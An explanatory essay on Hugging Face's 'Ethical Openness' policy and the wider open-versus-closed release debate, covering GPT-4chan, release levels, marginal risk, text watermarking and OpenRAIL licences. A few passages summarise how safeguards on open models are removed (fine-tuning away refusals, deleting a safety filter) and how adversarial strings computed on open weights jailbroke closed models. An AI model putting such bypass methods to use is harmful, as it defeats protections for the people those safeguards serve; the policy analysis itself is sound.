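# Hugging Face's 2023 essay "Ethical Openness" and its case for open release with safeguards

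## What the essay says and why Hugging Face wrote it

"Ethical Openness at Hugging Face" is a short essay by nine people at Hugging Face, published in the first half of 2023. The company runs the largest public website for sharing AI models, and the essay discusses how such a website should treat models that can do harm. The authors favour sharing models and datasets openly, with safeguards: documentation, licences that forbid listed uses, a button for reporting problems, and limits on access for particular models that need them. The company calls this combination ethical openness. Hugging Face also used the phrase in its *written evidence (LLM0019)* to the UK Parliament, where it wrote that such openness "requires implementing many types of safeguards".

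### The Hub, weights and release

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as a language-technology start-up and tried making chatbots before turning to tools for other developers. Its main product is the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload, document, discuss and download AI models and datasets. Each model has its own repository, a page with its files and a discussion forum. The Hub also hosts Spaces, apps that let visitors try a model in the browser without downloading anything. Gorwa and Veale (2024) reported more than 300,000 model repositories on the Hub in August 2023 in *Moderating model marketplaces*, a study of how such sites police user uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper that Hugging Face lists among its own research, analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

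A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can use the model on their own hardware without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, and share copies.

Open release means publishing the weights for download, with or without the code and the training data. Under closed release, the developer keeps the weights private and either gives outsiders no access or lets them send requests to its service, where it can filter the answers and shut out abusers. Irene Solaiman, the essay's lead author, had laid out the many arrangements in between as a gradient in a separate paper.

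Hugging Face has a commercial interest in releases at the open end of that range. It charges for the hardware that runs Spaces and sells services for deploying models. Gorwa and Veale explain that these products attract customers because the Hub is the main host for open models. In 2023, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and other large technology companies invested more than $200 million in the firm at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. This doesn't make the essay's reasoning wrong, but a company in this position was unlikely to conclude that developers should withhold their weights.

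### GPT-4chan, June 2022

Hugging Face had to deal with a harmful model well before it had written down how to make such decisions. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, where users often post racist, antisemitic and misogynist material. Bots running the model then posed as people and posted on /pol/ more than 30,000 times over a few days. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher estimated was over a tenth of the board's traffic that day.

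Kilcher withheld the bot code but put the model on the Hub, along with a playground where visitors could try prompts. Fortune (2022) quoted his own warning that "the model is quite vile". His choice of base model shows the practical difference between open and closed release. The graduate student Kathryn Cramer pointed out to Vice that GPT-3, OpenAI's stronger closed model, had guardrails against this kind of use. Kilcher therefore had to build on GPT-J, whose weights anyone could download and retrain.

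Much of the argument took place on the model's discussion page. In the first thread, *Decision to Post*, KCramer accepted that someone might train a model on 4chan data and test it, but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted access to the model restricted as it is for medical datasets, where applicants register, describe their research and sign an agreement on use. Kilcher responded with a challenge to name one concrete harm that this model makes possible and that GPT-2 or GPT-J, both free to download, does not.

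The question is fair, since removing a model achieves little if people can easily download an equally harmful one. But GPT-J was not as harmful without fine-tuning, and Kilcher's upload let others skip that step. The Gradient (2022), which reconstructed the affair from public messages, found that the project had taken roughly three months and argued that a ready-made model would help anyone who could program but knew little about AI.

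Three days after the release, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, joined the thread. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but wrote that, after much internal debate, the company would leave the model up as long as the model card (the page documenting the model) and the video clearly warned about its problems and the interactive demo stayed off. He said the field could learn how a model trained on such data behaves. He also said that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, which suggested weaknesses in the test.

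That last benefit was smaller than it appeared. All of these models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, because the test gives higher scores to models that haven't absorbed common false beliefs. The Gradient therefore suggested that fine-tuning had made GPT-4chan forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training on random text would have raised its score further.

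Users in the thread also saw a flaw in the second condition. Switching off the demo stopped curious visitors from generating a few posts at a time, but anyone who downloaded the weights could still generate posts by the thousand, as Kilcher had just demonstrated. Several users asked the company to take the model down until it could restrict access properly. Hugging Face then rushed out a gating feature, which makes users request access or accept terms before downloading, and switched it on for GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads completely. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times.

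According to Gorwa and Veale, the company then had no content policy covering such a case and no structured trust-and-safety department like those at social media platforms. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before uploading. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote in a message reproduced by The Gradient that the gate had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

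The block also had critics, including an anonymous user who objected that "a model is a tool", implying that responsibility lies with whoever uses it. The same weights could help a researcher build a hate speech detector or help someone run a harassment campaign, and a host cannot tell from the file which use a downloader intends. Gorwa and Veale accept that a model is a tool, but they argue that a host has more to consider with a model than with a single piece of content. A hateful post can distress the people who read it, whereas a model connected to an automated system can keep producing such posts indefinitely. The objection is still a reason not to judge a model by its worst possible use, and a host that takes it seriously has to consider each case on its facts.

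By September 2022, the company had some of the safeguards it had lacked in June. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), dated 22 September, Hugging Face announced that users could now flag models and Spaces for ethical or legal problems, and pointed to a new code of conduct and new content guidelines. The newsletter came from the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group of staff from across the company. They chose not to be a dedicated ethics team because they wanted everyone at the company to share the responsibility. Instead of publishing a general list of principles, they promised to explain their thinking project by project. Neither this newsletter nor the 2023 essay mentions GPT-4chan, so its influence on them is an inference from the timing and from how closely the later safeguards match what the company had lacked that June.

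### The essay's argument

The essay is Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. The company's ethics page lists it directly above a press article of 22 March 2023, and Delangue linked to it in testimony to the US Congress on 22 June. Five people signed it, but the citation at the end credits nine, in descending order of contribution: Irene Solaiman, Giada Pistilli, Nima Boscarino, Yacine Jernite, Elizabeth Allendorf, Margaret Mitchell, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Nathan Lambert and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni. Solaiman was the company's Head of Global Policy by December 2023, according to SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023). Pistilli is a philosopher whose work at the company covers the ethical and legal issues raised by what people share on the Hub, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Giada Pistilli*. Mitchell was among the researchers who first proposed model cards.

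"Ethical Openness" starts from Hugging Face's mission, "to democratize good machine learning". The company argues that open development spreads power because it lets many people work on AI that fits their own needs and values, and lets more people look for harms and try to prevent them. In the same paragraph, it acknowledges that openness "faces the tension of less risk control". Hugging Face claims that wide participation is worth having and that a host can regain some of the control it gives up, but it does not claim that an open model is easier to keep safe than a closed one.

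The authors acknowledge the difficulty. Models change quickly, and as their output becomes more varied, it can go wrong in more ways. The training data is so large that biases are hard to find. Harm also depends on context and often falls hardest on minority communities, so people from many backgrounds need to help judge it. As hosts, the authors accept responsibility for harm that the Hub might amplify.

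"Ethical Openness" therefore argues against an "all-or-nothing" view of release. The same model can do good in one setting and damage in another, so a host that can only publish or refuse it must either allow the damage or block the good. With "more levers of control" over how people share and reuse a model, the host can allow the good uses at less risk. This is a sound argument for having intermediate options, but the essay offers no evidence on whether the particular levers reduce harm.

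### Tags for good work, safeguards for the rest

The first part of the programme encourages ethical work. Staff reviewed the Spaces that users had contributed and created six tags for such work. The makers of rigorous work follow good practice by examining failures, auditing for bias, protecting privacy and telling users about the project's limitations. Hugging Face's ethics page gives examples such as demonstrations of models failing across gender or skin type. Consentful work supports the self-determination of people who use or are affected by a technology. Socially conscious work applies technology to social, environmental and scientific ends, while sustainable work tries to make machine learning ecologically sustainable. Inclusive work broadens who builds AI and benefits from it, and inquisitive work examines inequality and power. The tags help visitors find good projects and give developers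 examples to follow, but they do not restrict harmful models, which are left untagged.

The safeguards are meant for that problem. When the company judges an artifact, the essay's word for anything people share on the Hub, it will look at three things: where the artifact came from, how its developers have handled it, and how people have used it. In GPT-4chan's case the origin was a hateful forum, the developer had documented the dangers and then set his bots loose anyway, and the use so far was 30,000 posts. The authors do not explain how to weigh the three against each other, or how bad any of them must be before the company acts. Hugging Face lists six measures that it was already taking:

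- a flagging feature, with which any logged-in user can report a model, dataset, Space or discussion that may break the content guidelines
- monitoring of the discussion boards under the code of conduct
- model cards for the most-downloaded models, covering social impacts, biases, and intended and out-of-scope uses
- audience tags such as "Not For All Audiences", which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual content
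- promotion of Open Responsible AI Licenses, which allow free use of a model but forbid listed harmful ones
- research into which models and datasets have the greatest potential for misuse, or a record of it

Several of these safeguards need the uploader's cooperation. Anyone can propose the "Not For All Audiences" tag for someone else's model, but it appears only if the model's owners accept the change. The uploader also chooses the licence. Flagging a repository opens a discussion on its community page, where Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to respond. These measures can help a developer who wants to fix an overlooked problem, but an uploader who means to cause trouble can ignore them.

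When the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face staff consider four stronger steps.

| Step | Who has to act | Effect on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the artifact's visibility in the trending tab and in feeds | Hugging Face | Fewer people come across it; anyone can still download it |
| Request that gating be enabled | The uploader | Users must ask for access or accept terms first |
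| Request that the model be made private | The uploader | The public can no longer see or download it |
| Disable access | Hugging Face | Nobody can download it |

The two middle steps, which would limit access to a model but keep it on the Hub, depend on the uploader's consent. If the uploader refuses, the company can make the model harder to find or block it outright, but the essay describes no option in between. The company seems technically able to gate a model itself, since Delangue told users in June 2022, in the thread KCramer had started, that "we" had just enabled the gate for GPT-4chan. Asking first fits the company's preference for collaboration with developers, and its requests carry some weight because it can also disable access. But the authors set no deadline for an answer, name no consequence for a refusal, and promise only to "consider" the four steps.

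All four also affect only the Hub's own copy. Disabling access stops new downloads from the website but doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. One user had copied GPT-4chan's weights to the Internet Archive, and when another user complained of being unable to load the model, the first posted the link on the model's discussion page.

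## The argument for open release with safeguards, and the case for closed release

The essay does not discuss copies like the one on the Internet Archive, which survive a block on the Hub. Its argument for open release takes up only a few sentences, which come down to four steps:

1. Open development spreads power and lets the people a system affects examine it for harm.
2. Whether a model or dataset does good or harm depends on the context in which people use it.
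3. An "all-or-nothing" choice between publishing and withholding ignores that context.
4. More levers of control over sharing and reuse therefore allow more openness at less risk.

Hugging Face offers little else in the essay against closed release. The fourth step also supports closed release. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more ways to control use than a platform that hosts downloads, since it can read requests, cap how many each user makes and close accounts. If such controls were all that mattered, a closed service with plenty of them would be the best choice. So the case for open weights depends on the first step, and on whether spreading power is worth the control that the developer gives up. Hugging Face and its staff argued that point more fully elsewhere.

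### Six levels of access

The essay's lead author had published a longer analysis, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), in February 2023. It reviewed how developers had released AI systems from 2018 to 2022 and sorted the methods into six levels.

| Level, with an example | What outsiders get | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Imagen) | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | The developer keeps full control | Only the developer can study the system |
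| Staged (GPT-2) | Successive versions over weeks or months | Time to study risks between stages | A leak can cut the schedule short |
| Hosted (Midjourney) | Prompts and outputs through an app or web page | Non-experts can try the model, and the developer can revoke access | Outside research stays shallow |
| API, a connection for other software (GPT-3) | Queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | More research is possible, and the developer can track and limit users | Training data and other components stay hidden |
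| Downloadable (Meta's OPT) | The weights | Researchers can study the model in depth | Misuse is hard to track, and users can disable filters |
| Fully open (GPT-J, BLOOM) | Weights, data, code and documentation | The widest auditing and participation | Nobody can gate access, and controls are hard to enforce |

The more open a release is, the more outsiders can audit the model and the less the developer controls it. GPT-J, the model that Kilcher retrained on 4chan posts, is at the most open level. The middle levels are less stable than they look. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

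Solaiman's main worry about the closed end is concentration of power. Few companies have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build and sell large systems. Most are in Western countries, yet they decide how their systems behave for users everywhere, and they rarely employ the people their systems harm most. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly released near the open end, while large companies tended to keep bigger ones closed. Solaiman allows that bigger models may need more care, but the pattern would look the same if the companies were protecting their business.

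Opening a model's weights doesn't by itself give the people it affects control over it, though. Auditing a model takes technical skill, and Solaiman notes that few tools exist for analysing the huge datasets behind these systems. Gated access also requires someone to decide who can use the model, so when Hugging Face restricts a model, it takes back some of the power it set out to distribute.

### What Hugging Face told lawmakers

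Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, told the US Congress that ethical openness combines institutional policies such as documentation, technical safeguards such as gating, and community safeguards such as moderation, a definition the essay never states. He accepted that open systems can attract malicious actors, but added that people can misuse any system, so closed ones need safeguards too. He also argued that a closed system can hide illegal or harmful training data from researchers and democratic institutions. Delangue cited a Stanford study of developers' compliance with the planned EU AI Act, in which many scored under 25 percent and Hugging Face's BigScience project was the only one above 75. The score supports his claim about transparency, but a transparent developer can still release a model that people abuse.

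In September 2023, Hugging Face made a similar case to the House of Lords. The developer of a fully closed model may lack outside expertise to guide its safety work. A hosted model can still generate disinformation, though its developer can learn from user feedback. A fully open model helps research but can be misused. These points are true, but neither document compares the size of the risks, which anyone choosing between two release methods needs to know.

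The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. The harms Hugging Face listed for the Lords were mostly social, such as stereotypes, unequal performance, loss of privacy and environmental costs. Outside scrutiny is a remedy for these, because developers may not notice that a model fails people unlike themselves, and a late correction still does some good. Advocates of closed release worry most about someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Even one success could do the harm they fear, and scrutiny afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

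### A watermark built on an open model

Delangue's most concrete example of safety research that openness made possible was a watermark for AI-written text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested it on OPT, a language model whose weights Meta had released, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The watermarking program steps in between the scoring and the picking:

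1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which produces a number, and uses this number to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
3. It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, so that the model picks green tokens more often.

Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model. In a text of *T* tokens by a writer who knows nothing of the lists, about γ*T* should be green. If *G* of them are green, the test statistic is

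$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A cutoff of *z* = 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In one example with γ = 0.25, a passage of 36 tokens had 28 green ones, when 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening in unmarked text is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Kirchenbauer and colleagues then generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small version of OPT and detected 98.4 percent of them. Most of those they missed were passages in which each word nearly determined the next, such as text the model had memorised, because the bonus for green tokens rarely changes which word the model picks in such text.

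This is a fair example for Delangue, because the researchers had to alter the model's scores, and a service that returns only finished text would not have let them. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) still analyses how the method changes the share of green tokens. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the watermark for proprietary models. The program adds it while the model is running and stores nothing in the weights. The safeguard therefore works best on closed models, where a company can mark every answer its service sends out, whereas someone running downloaded weights can leave the step out.

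### The case for keeping weights private

Before OpenAI turned to secrecy, it tried delaying the release of a model. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the next two versions in stages and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the announcement.

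Solaiman, then at OpenAI, was the first author of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which describes how OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse. OpenAI found some people discussing misuse but no large-scale misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that skilled groups, such as state-sponsored ones, are much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the model anyway.

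Both sides can cite this history. OpenAI saw little of the abuse it had feared, and outsiders caught up within months. But the delay let OpenAI decide later whether to publish, whereas a developer cannot take back a model it has already published.

By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding much more. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered, which is why people like Solaiman distrust closed release.

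Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutes made the fullest argument for closed release later that year. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) stress that publication can't be undone. If someone discovers a dangerous use after the release, the developer can't recall the copies or make people install a corrected version. People update ordinary software because the update protects them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

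Downloading also lets users remove the safeguards. According to Seger and colleagues, deleting a single line of code disables Stable Diffusion's safety filter. If the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, users can fine-tune the refusals away, and nobody else sees the data they use. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect that data. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the technique also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

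Misusing a model costs far less than building one. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. An attacker looking for one flaw in critical infrastructure may need only a few answers from the model.

Supporters of open release often reply that openness helps defenders more than attackers, as it usually does with software. Seger and colleagues doubt that this is true of AI models. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and distribute the fix automatically. With a model, they may not understand what causes a fault, their fix may be partial, and many copies will never receive it. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers will differ between models and uses.

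These points matter more as the worst possible outcome gets worse. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, even a small chance of that might outweigh many useful applications. Seger and colleagues thought that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, and that the models of the time were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they argued that developers should withhold some future models, at least initially, and pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and special access for approved researchers. The Maryland team could have developed its watermark under such an arrangement if someone had approved the project. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may prefer friendly auditors and that approved users may leak the model, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model within a week.

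### Marginal risk

Kilcher had already raised the main reply to this case when he asked critics of GPT-4chan to name a harm that earlier models did not make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for answering this kind of question. Yacine Jernite, a co-author of the Hugging Face essay, also co-wrote the paper. It defines marginal risk as the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. To assess it, an analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties.

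Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the risk low for finding flaws in software, because in early 2024 they knew of no attacker who had automated this search with an open model. Hackers already had other automated tools for it, and defenders could use AI for the same purpose. They found considerable marginal risk, and no easy defence, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and then people with no skill could use the result on a laptop or phone. Guardrails on open models were easy to bypass, and people had already clearly been harmed.

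Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. On biological weapons, for example, they cited two experiments in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. These findings are a good reason to distrust vague warnings. But an incomplete study leaves the size of the risk unknown, and Kapoor and colleagues say that such gaps don't make the studies wrong.

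The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took the same approach in its July 2024 report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, which drew on 332 public comments. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

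NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open weights already in circulation. Under the last comparison, each release raises the level of risk against which people judge the next one, because nobody can withdraw released weights. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. The agency warned that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, but its test has no step for adding up the risk from successive releases.

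Marginal risk has other limits as a guide to release. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover unforeseen dangers. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model's release. The developer of a closed service could still respond by changing or withdrawing the model, but if the weights are open, it may be too late for anyone to stop the harm.

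### The dispute since 2025

Kapoor and colleagues gave automated hacking a low rating in early 2024, based on assumptions that better models could overturn. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the leading tools than attackers, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between them. They expected the risk to change as models and defences developed, so their result can't settle the question for newer models. Closed release doesn't fully address this threat either. A company can monitor requests to its service, but searching code for flaws is also ordinary defensive work, and Kapoor and colleagues were unsure whether a company could reliably distinguish it from hacking.

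In the later paper *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues turn from release to practical access. They argue that published weights do good or harm only when people can afford to run them, know how to use them and can get something useful out of them. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B even at reduced precision took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 in total. Such costs keep out many casual abusers, but also many university researchers.

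The need for powerful hardware is a weak safeguard, because people can rent it, and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 already ran on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues also accept that nobody can monitor a model that someone runs locally. They say that removing weights from hosting platforms can limit malicious actors' access, so a site like the Hub can help, but determined users can get the weights elsewhere. Hugging Face told NTIA that people can share weights through torrents, which need no central host, and Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B that way.

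A safeguard that still worked after download would change the argument more than any of this. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model had no suppressed ability for an attacker to restore. Seger and colleagues give a reason to expect this to hold up better than a filter. Removing a filter can take one deleted line of code, while teaching a model a dangerous skill takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. An attacker with all three could still teach the model what the developer left out. Developers would also have to recognise the dangerous material before training, and the method would not change models already in circulation. The essay's measures, such as model cards, licences and reporting, do not include a safeguard of this kind.

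### What the essay leaves unanswered

The essay argues convincingly that possible misuse is not enough reason to withhold a model. People can misuse almost any capable model, so withholding them all would block a great deal of useful work and leave a few companies in charge of the rest. The essay also partly answers the complaint about monitoring, since users can report harmful models and apps that others publish on the Hub, though they can't see what anyone does with a private copy. Its only answer to the problem of removable safeguards is licences, which forbid harmful uses but don't prevent them.

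"Ethical Openness" does not address extreme harm. A new model with a respectable origin, a careful developer and no record of misuse would satisfy all three of Hugging Face's criteria, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

The most serious gap in the safeguards is that they can't undo a release. The company's four stronger steps come only after the community has flagged a model, and by then people may have copied it, as happened with GPT-4chan. To deal with this, a host would need to check the most dangerous kinds of model before publication and allow time for the results to change the decision to publish. Solaiman had documented such a delay at OpenAI and included staged release among the six levels of access, but the essay doesn't propose a delay for the Hub.

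## Licences, access gates and model cards in practice

Developers who want to delay a wider release can put an access gate on a Hub model and let in only a few people at first. The gate, the licence and the model card are all safeguards that uploaders choose for themselves. Uploaders can skip all three, so their effect depends largely on how many uploaders use them and whether the safeguards stay in place when other people copy and adapt the model.

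### How OpenRAIL works

A licence gives people permission to use a work, usually on conditions. MIT and Apache 2.0, the most common open-source licences on the Hub, allow any use as long as people who pass the work on keep the licence text and copyright notices. The Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL), which the essay promotes, add a list of forbidden uses. The essay's examples include BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience project. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) explains that BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to break the law, to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

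The bans pass from one developer to the next as follows:

1. The developer publishes the model with the licence and its list of forbidden uses.
2. Anyone may then run the model, fine-tune it and share the result.
3. People who share the model, or a new model derived from it, must put the same bans into their own terms as "an enforceable provision".
4. They must also require their users to comply.

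A company could fine-tune BLOOM and offer the result to customers, but its contract would have to forbid them from using it to predict crimes. A licensee who breaks the licence's restrictions loses the rights the licence gave.

### Adoption since 2022

OpenRAIL spread quickly at first, helped by Stable Diffusion and the many models derived from it. Keller and Bonato (2023), in *The Growth of responsible AI licensing*, found that its share of licensed repositories on the Hub rose from 0.5 percent in September 2022 to 7 percent in January 2023. Gorwa and Veale cite the same research for a rise to 9.81 percent, which they describe as a share of all model repositories. Counting unlicensed models would lower the share, so the different base can't explain their higher figure. Their figure is close to the 10 percent that McDuff and colleagues found among licensed models in January 2023.

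Two other counts use broader categories. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, counted every licence that restricts how people use a model, such as the one for Meta's Llama. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, put licences written for machine learning in a single category.

| Date | Licences counted | Share of licensed models | Source |
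|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | RAIL family | 10% (4,035) | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
| January 2024 | RAIL family | 24.0% (41,700) | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 |
| April 2025 | Machine-learning licences | 19.0% (114,797) | Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 |
| 2025 | Any licence with use restrictions | 12.1% of almost 650,000 | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 |

The two 2025 counts differ, probably because the researchers classified licences in different ways. Both show more models under such licences than in January 2024, but a smaller share of the total. OpenRAIL also did less well when measured by downloads, ranking fourth in January 2024 behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licences.

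Use restrictions have since become more common among popular models, partly through companies' own licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with use policies were gaining downloads at the expense of licences that allow any use. Permissive licences are still the norm, though. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them on 61.4 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Another 17.8 percent had a custom licence with use restrictions, a group that includes Llama, DeepSeek and OpenRAIL models.

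### Objections to the licence

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, objects that BigScience's reusable version of the licence doesn't make clear who can enforce it. Suppose BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim, BigScience or the company could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. It is also unclear whether a developer who must "require" users to comply has to take violators to court. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could oblige later developers to enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and could let victims enforce the bans too.

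McDuff and colleagues, including Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis from the Hugging Face essay, worried more about the growing number of different licences. They compared 77 clauses from seven licences, sorted them into 22 types and proposed a standard core that developers could adapt to their field. An online tool built on this idea offers 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in its first 14 months. Standard wording makes it easier to see which uses a licence forbids, but it doesn't by itself settle who can sue, which was Mitchell's question.

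A second objection is that OpenRAIL is not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not allow a licence to exclude fields of use, and the free software movement puts the freedom to run a program for any purpose first. In practice, use restrictions can hinder later releases. The Allen Institute for AI first restricted the uses of its training dataset Dolma, then changed the licence, which enabled it to release models trained on the data under Apache 2.0.

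Supporters reply that OpenRAIL is one option among several. McDuff and colleagues argue that without such licences, many developers have to choose between releasing their work without restrictions and not releasing it at all. OpenRAIL gives the public more access if the developer would otherwise have kept the model private. The open-source objection is stronger when the developer would otherwise have used the MIT licence, because law-abiding users lose some freedom and the bans may not stop anyone else.

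Enforcement is the hardest problem. McDuff and colleagues (2025) point out that software can scan code to check whether a program uses a licensed model, but may not show whether the program breaks the licence's bans. Chae and colleagues add that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which traditionally requires a human author. Courts haven't settled this, but if copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence that relies on it has little force.

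Mitchell thinks a weakly enforced licence can still be useful, since a credible legal threat can deter people whom a court could identify and hold to account. This is a reasonable defence of OpenRAIL for established companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, but the threat would do much less to deter someone running an anonymous harassment campaign.

### What happens to licences when people reuse a model

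Most people who fine-tune a model keep its licence. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from the Hub and compared the licence labels of derived models with those of their parents. The labels matched in about 85 percent of some 320,000 cases. Where they differed, the derived model usually had the looser licence. For example, models derived from Google's Gemma that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's terms require developers to give recipients of a derived model a copy of the original agreement.

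Licence terms seem to get lost far more often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues took 9,112 popular models from the Hub, searched GitHub for Python code that loads them, and compared the licences of the models with those of the code. Only 0.4 percent of the applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that type. The researchers classed 35.5 percent of all links between models and applications as licence violations.

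That second figure depends heavily on their rules. They flagged only 3.2 percent when they used a European Union compatibility table that doesn't cover the use restrictions in machine-learning licences. They also found that an application's code can have a different licence as long as the developer includes the model's original terms. And a program that merely downloads a model from the Hub doesn't necessarily redistribute the weights. The 0.4 percent is still a problem for OpenRAIL, because people who use these applications will rarely learn of its use restrictions from the application's own licence.

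Developers neglect simpler licences as well. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These licences require little more than including the licence text and a copyright notice, yet 95.8 percent of the models lacked the full text. Among applications using models that had both, only 5.75 percent preserved the notice. By contrast, 74.2 percent of GitHub applications included both the text and a notice for their own licences. The losses therefore come partly from careless habits around AI models, which clearer wording in OpenRAIL would not fix.

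### The Xi Jinping removals

Hugging Face can enforce a licence on its own site without going to court, because its content policy restricts material that violates an applicable licence. In 2023 it used this power to remove a model that could make a synthetic voice of Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever a user wanted. The model was based on an open-source singing-voice project, and Hugging Face staff cited a clause in that project's custom, non-OpenRAIL licence that prohibited "religious and political activities".

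Hugging Face also took down an app named after Winnie-the-Pooh, without publishing a removal request. Gorwa and Veale found that the company had redacted parts of the request about the singing model. After journalists reported on their research, the company revealed more of the text and said that the rightsholder had sent the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had pressured anyone.

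In 2021, the Chinese authorities had sent GitHub similar requests about Xi voice software, based on Chinese law. GitHub apparently refused to remove the software worldwide. At Hugging Face, a sentence in a private licence was sufficient grounds for removing what many countries would consider legitimate satire.

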